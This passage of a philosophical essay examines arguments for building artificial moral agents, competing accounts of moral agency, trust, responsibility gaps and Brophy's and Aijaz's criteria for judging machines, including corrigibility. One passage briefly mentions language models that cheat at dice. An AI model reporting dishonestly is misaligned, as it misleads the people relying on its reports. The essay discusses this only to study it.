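Erica Neely makes a more modest claim in the same reply, that AMAs make people confront dilemmas they have mostly ignored. Any driver could face an unavoidable crash and have to choose what to hit, but few people thought about that choice until somebody had to program a car to make it. This is a real benefit, but people got much of it before the cars existed, because a plan to build them was enough to start the argument.

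### Language models as instruments

MedEthEx needs a person to turn a case into scores, whereas a language model can read the story. A psychologist who wanted to know which details affect people's moral judgements could try thousands of versions of a story on a model, then test the most interesting ones on people. This only helps if the model resembles people in the relevant way, and experiments by Cheung and colleagues in 2025 and Kasat and colleagues in 2026 are discouraging. Most of their models would have misled the psychologist by showing a bias towards answering "no" that people do not have, or a moral maturity that most people lack.

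Averages can also hide disagreement. If 60% of people would report a colleague for fraud and a model outputs "report" every time, it matches the majority view but doesn't reflect the other 40%. Kierans and colleagues cite benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 that test whether models capture the spread of moral opinion in a population.

So far, we have arguably learned more about people by using machines in experiments than by using them as substitutes for people. When Köbis and colleagues let people delegate their reports of die rolls, they learned how much people's honesty depends on having to state a lie explicitly. While testing models, Kilov and colleagues found that members of the public did not rate philosophers' moral analysis above that of other members of the public. Neither finding required a machine with moral competence, and the first began with a very simple program.

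Kierans and colleagues also distinguish two tasks that match two of the kinds of learning. The "moral value problem" is to predict what people will judge. For a question *q* and a population *π*, a model has to estimate

$$P(j \mid q, \pi)$$

which is the probability of each possible judgement *j*. The "moral norm problem" is to take a moral theory, apply its principles to the morally relevant features of the case, and give both a judgement and a valid justification for it. A model can do well at either task and badly at the other. It may know, for example, that people care a lot about harm. That does not tell it whether to add up the harm to everyone, as a utilitarian would, or to refuse to use one person merely as a means, as a follower of Kant would.

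Existing tests cover the value problem far better. None of the nine that Kierans and colleagues examined combined a shared vocabulary of moral norms, an assessment of the model's reasoning, and a check on whether it noticed the morally relevant features. One cause is that psychologists have standard questionnaires about values, but nobody has systematically recorded which principles each moral theory endorses and how those principles apply in different contexts. Gips hoped that programming would make people do this kind of work. More than thirty years later, nobody has finished it, although developers have built machines that can discuss all the theories.

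This also limits what people can learn from the models. Anyone can read MedEthEx's four conditions and look for a mistake, as with the case of the infected cut. A language model can handle far more cases, but it contains no comparable list to check. Even a model that solved both of Kierans's problems would not settle how we ought to live, because populations and theories can both be wrong.

### A non-human point of view

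A machine that disagrees with us might help us learn about morality. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that human nature shapes all human beliefs, and that consulting more humans won't correct for this because they share that nature. An artificial agent with different senses and memory, and without our biological drives, might expose assumptions that every human shares. Comparing its values with ours could make moral theory more objective.

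Gudmunsen supports this with research on cognitive diversity, the variety of perspectives and problem-solving methods in a group. In a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, groups of varied problem-solvers often outperform groups made up of the best individual problem-solvers. Gudmunsen acknowledges that the evidence from real groups is mixed. One review of eighty studies found that diversity had negative effects on group performance, perhaps because members who think differently quarrel more.

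The model is also hard to apply to ethics because its problem-solvers all score solutions in the same way and can recognise an improvement when one of them finds it, whereas people who disagree about morality often disagree about how to score the solutions. If an artificial agent saw nothing special about a parent's duty to a child, we would learn that the duty does not seem obvious to every possible mind. We would still have to decide whether the agent had escaped a human prejudice or missed something important.

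Today's language models are also poor candidates for the role, because they learned about morality from human writing. Gudmunsen thinks the agent would need a nature and values of its own, doubts that most designed systems could have them, and therefore proposes letting artificial agents evolve. That would mean deliberately creating a machine whose values might differ from ours. Gudmunsen treats the benefit as one reason among others for building such a machine and does not try to settle whether it outweighs the dangers.

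### A prototype or a product

Most of this knowledge can be gained without selling an AMA, or even finishing one. Anderson and colleagues got their principle from four written cases, and MedEthEx is an adviser, not an AMA. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would let academics continue such research during their moratorium, so they would have little reason to change their proposal even if the argument from learning succeeded completely.

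Anyone making this argument also has to show that the research is worth its cost. Formosa and Ryan concede that people might have made similar progress without trying to build AMAs, but reply that this does not mean they would have. That is a reasonable defence of a small project like MedEthEx. It would justify an expensive one only if cheaper methods, such as asking ethicists to judge all 18 cases and write down their reasons, had already been tried and people had learned less from them.

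Some questions do require machines outside the laboratory. For example, four written cases can't show whether patients become more considerate or more demanding after a year with a robot that never responds angrily. Researchers could study this without putting the robot on the market, by running a trial with a few dozen volunteers who were free to return it.

The Andersons also hope that machines that behave better than most humans will serve as role models. People would have to meet the machines for this to happen, so the hope, if it were well founded, would be a reason to build them as products. But people admire a patient nurse partly because it is hard for her to stay patient at the end of a long shift, which it isn't for a robot.

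## What each reason assumes about moral agency

A robot that never answers angrily behaves patiently, but whether it can have the virtue of patience depends on what a moral agent is, and philosophers disagree widely about that. The definition matters because some reasons for building moral machines require only that the machines produce good results, while others sound convincing mainly because we picture something like a person.

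### Four accounts of moral agency

Suppose a hospital robot gives a patient twice the safe dose of a painkiller, and she nearly dies. Nobody told it to do this, and nobody was controlling it.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, would call the robot a moral agent. On their account, an agent responds to its surroundings by changing its state (interactivity), as when the robot hears a patient and turns towards her. It can also change state without a stimulus (autonomy), as when the robot starts its evening round, and change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability), as when the robot learns to visit light sleepers first. An agent that meets these three conditions is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil.

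All of this depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to describe. A nurse who watches the robot for a month sees its rules change. A programmer who reads its code may see a single learning procedure that never changes, so at that level the robot is not adaptable and therefore not an agent. Morality is a threshold on the chosen features. If the threshold is 10 milligrams of the drug in four hours, the robot is good as long as every dose stays within it, and evil once any dose exceeds it.

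Floridi and Sanders's account lets an inspector judge software without first deciding whether it has a mind. It also separates morality from responsibility, so a robot can be a source of evil without being to blame. Animals and organisations can count as moral agents too, which Floridi and Sanders accept as a drawback of their approach.

But a threshold measures only what the robot did, not why. Suppose one robot stays under 10 milligrams because it weighs the danger to the patient, and another because its syringe holds no more than that. Their records are equally good, but only the first robot gives us any reason to expect it to be careful with a different drug.

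Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts from the idea that an agent performs acts. People and dogs do, but a tree that grows leaves does not. A moral agent must also be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules, so that it makes sense to hold it accountable. Himma argues that these abilities presuppose consciousness. If the robot that gave the overdose is not conscious, the overdose is terrible but is not a wrongful act by the robot.

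Semler (2025) disputes this, arguing that the core capacities for moral agency could exist without consciousness. Some versions of the consciousness requirement are too strong even for people. A man who forgets to collect his daughter from school is not aware that he is neglecting her, but he is still responsible. A weaker version, which the philosopher Maureen Sie defends, requires an agent to be conscious in general but not of each thing it does, and the forgetful father meets this requirement. Defenders of the weaker version still have to explain what consciousness would add to a machine that could already recognise a moral reason, weigh it and act on it. Their best answer is probably that such a machine could not feel guilt or suffer a punishment, which matters for blame but less obviously for good decisions.

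The computer ethicists Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller criticised Floridi and Sanders in 2008 for a different reason. They thought people were still deciding how to understand computers that behave independently, and that describing the machines in a way that hid the humans behind them was dangerous. For questions of responsibility, they wanted descriptions that kept a machine "tethered" to the people who create and deploy it. After the overdose, they would ask who set the dose limit and why no nurse checked it.

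However, the person the machine is tethered to may have had no way to prevent the harm. Formosa and Ryan report an in-between view, that developers and owners are not fully responsible because their machines make some decisions on their own. Johnson and Miller could reply that somebody still chose to put an unpredictable machine on the ward. That is often a good reply, but it establishes responsibility for taking a risk, which is not quite the same as responsibility for the overdose.

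Sison and Redín take their account from Aristotle. A voluntary act originates in an agent who wants something and knows what she is doing. To judge the act, we must consider what she did, what she intended, and the circumstances. If a man gives money to the poor only for the publicity, his intention spoils the act.

Aristotle also distinguished action (*praxis*) from production (*poiesis*). Acting generously makes a person more generous, whereas the purpose of making a chair is the chair, and it matters little whether a person or a machine makes it. Sison and Redín argue that machines can only produce, because their goals are set for them and they choose only the means. On this view, the robot's wrong dose is a faulty product, much like a crooked chair leg from a badly set lathe.

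People do not choose their starting points either, since a nurse's compassion comes from her genes and upbringing. Sison and Redín would answer that free will and understanding belong to human life and depend on a soul, which they admit is "empirically unverifiable". Anyone who doubts that souls exist needs another reason to treat the nurse's origins differently from the robot's. Sison and Redín also say they "would not hesitate" to recognise a general-purpose moral machine as a moral agent if one existed, apparently even if it lacked consciousness. That is hard to reconcile with their view that only living humans can be moral agents. The concession was easy to make in 2021, but language models now discuss almost any moral subject, even if they do not reliably act on what they say.

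Today's robot would not be to blame for the overdose under any of the four accounts. The accounts differ mainly on whether something that cannot be blamed can still be a moral agent.

### Equals or tools

In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Fabio Fossa suggests that ambiguity in the word "agent" explains much of the dispute over artificial moral agents. In computer science, an agent is roughly a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time in pursuit of an agenda, which covers both people and thermostats. Some philosophers imagine artificial moral agents as the equals of human agents, which might replace us. Others imagine them as tools that carry out tasks on their own within constraints that matter morally to the people involved. Fossa prefers the second view, and says that van Wynsberghe and Robbins' criticisms apply only to machines conceived as equals.

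He adds that Johnson and the other sceptics they cite would probably not object to such tools. He credits those sceptics with providing the basis for the tool conception, because they insisted that a machine's morality depends on humans.

This diagnosis is helpful, but it does not fully answer the critique. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins do seem to have equals in mind when they worry that the word "moral" suggests a robot that cares about its user. But other parts of the critique apply to tools as well. A kettle needs neither a tool's moral reasoning nor an equal's, and AlphaGo is safe because it can only play Go. Deciding whether a fourth glass of wine is misuse is just as hard for a tool as for an equal.

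Writers other than the critics also treat some possible machines as our equals. In the same reply, Alejandro Rosas predicts that AI with human-level intelligence will "reach the status of a person". Erica Neely thinks it would be wrong to forbid a true AI ever to harm a human, because that would deny it the right to defend itself. The Andersons, by contrast, state clearly that their machines are not full ethical agents. An advocate can hold either view, but cannot consistently promise customers a tool and defend it with arguments about persons.

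A machine that was our equal would also be a poor product. Formosa and Ryan accept that a machine with consciousness, intentionality and free will would deserve rights like ours, and they expect that it might refuse to work if people mistreated it. They do not consider this a reason not to create one, just as the wrongness of enslaving children is no reason not to have children. But if the machine had such rights, a hospital that wanted it as a night nurse would have to hire it rather than buy it, and it could resign.

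### The notion of agency behind each reason

For each reason, the table below gives the weakest notion of agency on which the reason works and the notion that its appeal suggests. A "causal agent" is an agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense, meaning one whose actions can do good or evil. Explicit and full agents are Moor's categories, and only a full agent can answer for what it does.

| Reason | Weakest notion on which it works | Notion its appeal suggests |
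|---|---|---|
| Inevitability | Causal agent that makes decisions with moral effects once people automate a whole task | Explicit agent |
| Preventing harm | No moral agent for most hazards; explicit agent when safety conflicts with a person's wishes and there is no time to ask anyone | Full agent that cares whether people get hurt |
| Complexity | Explicit agent whose judgement carries over to new situations | Full agent with an adult's good sense |
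| Public trust | No moral agent if people only need to rely on it; explicit agent if they need to understand its principles | Full agent that means well |
| Preventing misuse | No moral agent if a fixed rule is enough; explicit agent if the answer depends on who is asking and why | Full agent with a conscience |
| Superior reasoning | Explicit agent, or just an adviser, that applies agreed norms better than people do | Full agent with wisdom and moral authority |
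| Consistency | No moral agent, since a fixed rule can be consistent | Full agent with integrity |
| Learning about morality | No moral agent, since a program can analyse cases without acting | Full agent with a moral outlook of its own |

A gap between the two columns is a fault when the argument equivocates, that is, when a premise is true only in a weak sense of "moral agent" but the conclusion needs a stronger one. Otherwise the gap need not be a fault, because advertising often promises more than an argument needs.

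Sison and Redín make a similar charge against Formosa and Ryan. They say that Moor's classification calls a kettle "ethical" because it can hurt someone, a cash machine because it is reliable, and an explicit agent because it follows an algorithm whose rules happen to be about ethics. The word does change its meaning, but Moor defined each category separately, so the change misleads only if someone draws a conclusion that depends on it.

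We can test whether an argument relies on a shift in the meaning of "moral agent" by keeping one meaning throughout. One argument is that artificial moral agents are inevitable because machines are entering hospitals, where their actions can harm people. If a moral agent is just a causal agent, this is true but uninteresting, because critics already agree that such machines are coming. If it is an explicit agent, the conclusion does not follow from the spread of robots. The argument looks strong only if the meaning changes partway through. Fossa's narrower version passes the test because Fossa claims only that fully automating a task leaves decisions with moral effects to a machine.

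The argument from consistency fails less obviously. We admire a consistent judge partly because she sticks to her principles when a powerful defendant threatens her. A robot that follows a fixed rule has no fear to overcome, so its consistency is useful but isn't integrity. We can still value the robot for making repeatable decisions, but that doesn't justify giving it the respect we give the judge.

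An advocate of the argument from complexity equivocates if they assume that any machine with "moral judgement" will cope with new situations as a sensible adult would. The argument avoids this problem if the advocate tests how well the machine's judgement carries over to new situations. The arguments from harm and misuse also work with an explicit agent, or something less, as long as nobody infers from the word "moral" that the machine will care about the victim. The argument from learning requires more than an explicit agent only when people hope to learn from a machine's own moral outlook, as Gudmunsen does.

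### The hard cases: trust and superior reasoning

Trust is a harder case because what people want seems to include the stronger kind of agency. The argument is that we trust people of good character, and machines that act on moral principles will have good character, so we can trust them too. But good character in a person includes goodwill, whereas in the machine it means only that certain principles guide its behaviour.

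The best answer is to give up goodwill and settle for the trust that Formosa and Ryan base on understanding a machine's principles. A defendant who knows that a judge follows the law may trust her even though she plainly dislikes him. People could trust the Andersons' robot in this way more easily than a language model, whose stated reasons may not be its real ones.

This answer supports only a narrower version of the advocates' original argument. A patient could reasonably expect the Andersons' robot to keep her secret if its principle required that, but not to feel bad about letting her down.

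The argument from superior reasoning has a similar problem. Sison and Redín object that being good at chess is very different from being morally good. A chess program's goal, winning, is external to the program, whereas moral goodness belongs to the agent as a whole. A machine might therefore be an expert in one field of ethics without being a moral agent.

Defenders can accept this. In the joint reply, Ben Byford compares the issue to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in a text conversation. Byford argues that if we care only about what the machine does, it makes little difference whether we call it moral. Sison and Redín's own distinction partly supports him. A list of which patients to treat first is a product, and we can judge it without asking what kind of being wrote it. If a machine's lists save more lives and treat patients fairly, an emergency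 ward has a good reason to use them.

But the argument also assumes that whoever reasons better should decide. People tend to accept this when they think of doctors, who have to explain their decisions and can lose their licences. Producing better lists does not make a machine accountable in that way. The defenders' best answer is that someone else can be accountable instead. A hospital can adopt the machine's list and take responsibility for the results, as it already does for blood tests.

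That answer works when people agree on what the decision is for. It is less convincing when they disagree, as a family might when deciding whether to move a dying father into a hospice. The family may want the decision made by people who love him and will have to live with it, even if a machine would reason better. The answer also doesn't work for Gips's moral saint, because we call people saints for their character as well as their results.

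### When a machine does harm

If machines are not full agents, somebody else has to answer for the harm they do. Formosa and Ryan discuss three worries. People may blame the machine when they should blame its developers or owners. It may be that nobody is fully responsible, which is called a responsibility gap. And it may be impossible to hold a machine responsible, because nobody knows how to punish one.

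Misdirected blame is a real danger, since Formosa and Ryan cite evidence that people treat robots as responsible even when the robots clearly are not. It is also convenient for a hospital to tell a family that the robot made a mistake.

Robert Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons shows how a responsibility gap could arise. Suppose a weapon unlawfully kills civilians, although nobody programmed it to do so, could have foreseen the deaths, or could control the weapon once it was running. It then seems unfair to blame any person, and the weapon cannot be blamed either. Sparrow considers this a reason not to use such weapons.

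Those conditions rarely hold for long. After one overdose, the hospital and the manufacturer can foresee another, so they are responsible for leaving the robot in use. Frequent updates make harm harder to foresee, because each new version may cause a kind nobody has seen before.

Formosa and Ryan treat the gap as a practical problem that regulation or convention can solve. A law could make the manufacturer or owner of a driverless car fully liable for what it does. They also cite a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin for a compulsory tax or insurance policy, which all users would pay because they all expose others to risk.

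Suppose a million driverless cars kill ten people a year, and each death costs $2 million in compensation. Each user would pay $20 a year. Sison and Redín object that collective schemes like this encourage free-riding and carelessness. A flat charge might do so, because if one manufacturer made half of the cars and they caused eight of the ten deaths, its customers would still pay only $20. But an insurer could charge them $32 and everyone else $8, which would give the manufacturer a reason to improve its cars.

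Compensation does not satisfy people who want to see someone punished. The philosopher John Danaher calls this a "retribution gap". Formosa and Ryan reply that we should think of responsibility as shared across a network of people, so an owner or developer can be partly responsible without controlling the machine from moment to moment. This helps when several people were each careless. If nobody was careless, punishing one of them would be unjust, and it seems better to leave the wish for retribution unsatisfied.

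Sison and Redín's account of voluntary action helps divide up responsibility. They imagine someone who ignores the instructions for a self-driving car and sits in the back on a busy motorway. He chooses to do something that makes a crash likely without choosing the crash itself, so the crash is indirectly voluntary. If the car had crashed while he was in the driver's seat and paying attention, it would be more reasonable to look for a mistake by the designers.

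In their part of the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons call machines' lack of responsibility "a good feature", because they do not want machines to be able to act unethically and they want the designers and builders to take the blame for any unethical behaviour. Sison and Redín agree that people should take the blame, but they think that something incapable of acting badly is probably not free, and so not a moral agent. The two sides nearly agree on what the machine is like but disagree on whether to call it moral.

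The Andersons' view combines two claims that need separate support. A machine can lack moral responsibility and still do harm, as language models that cheat at dice show. But it helps to know in advance that blaming the machine is never enough. The designers may not always be to blame, however. A doctor who gave the robot the wrong dose limit, or a hospital that used it for a job it was not built for, should answer for that.

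### Setting the question aside

Some recent work tries to avoid the dispute over agency. Brophy, who would test a language model for each job instead of asking whether it is a moral agent, also leaves responsibility to one side, remarking only that it is probably shared among designers, companies and regulators. He proposes ten criteria:

- moral concordance, or behaviour that fits widely accepted principles
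- context sensitivity
- normative integrity, or keeping to a set of values
- metaethical awareness, which includes respect for moral disagreement
- resilience, for example against people trying to manipulate it
- trustworthiness
- corrigibility, or openness to correction
- partial transparency
- functional autonomy, or the ability to work independently within ethical limits
- moral imagination

Corrigibility is easier to justify if a robot is not a full moral agent. If the hospital's robot is a tool, its owners can correct it after the overdose without asking its permission, whereas rewriting a full agent's values would itself be a serious moral matter.

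Brophy admits that several of the criteria are hard to measure and that current tools cannot guarantee moral competence. He illustrates the criteria with imaginary situations facing a driverless public bus, and reports that GPT-4o could already resolve these impressively. But GPT-4o only described what the bus should do. Brophy wants to judge systems by their behaviour, so the system that drives the bus would have to pass the test.

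In *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, Aijaz offers five grounds for challenging a machine's decision. Suppose a care robot tells a patient's daughter that her mother has missed a pill. The patient could object on ethical grounds that the robot broke a confidence, or on epistemological grounds that it wrongly believed she was confused. She could object that it cannot explain its decision. On empirical grounds, she could show that telling her daughter led to an outcome nobody intended, such as a quarrel that worsened her illness. The remaining ground, which Aijaz calls evaluative and considers the most important, is that people had no way to give the robot feedback, intervene or overrule it.

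None of these complaints requires the patient to prove that the robot is or is not a moral agent. But Aijaz acknowledges that people usually contest a machine only after it is in public use, that medicine and war do not always allow time for a challenge, and that a problem is easier to contest once it affects a whole community. A challenge may therefore come too late, and a single patient with an unusual complaint may get little help.

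The right to overrule the machine also conflicts with the argument from misuse. If any human can overrule it, a burglar can overrule his robot's refusal to help him steal. Somebody has to decide who may intervene, and the person making a harmful request often cannot be allowed to.

The philosophers Behdadi and Munthe go further and call the debate over artificial moral agency "practically inert". They would rather ask how far machines should take part in human practices that normally assume moral agency and responsibility. Their question suits most of the reasons in the table better. A regulator doesn't need a theory of agency to decide whether a driverless bus is safe enough, whether a robot refuses the right requests, or whether its decisions are consistent. Researchers can learn from a program like MedEthEx without deciding what kind of being it is.

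Advocates who make the stronger claims about trust or superior reasoning have to defend a view of moral agency, because testing alone can't establish those claims. Tests can show that a robot is reliable, but not that it means well. They can show that its decisions are better than a doctor's by an agreed standard, but not that it should have the final say when the standard is in dispute.

Responsibility also remains, even if everyone agrees that the robot is a tool. If it wrongly tells the daughter about the missed pill, a technician can change its settings and an insurer can pay for any harm. If the patient wants an apology, someone at the company or the care service will have to give it. The company and the care service should decide who that will be before the robot enters the patient's home.
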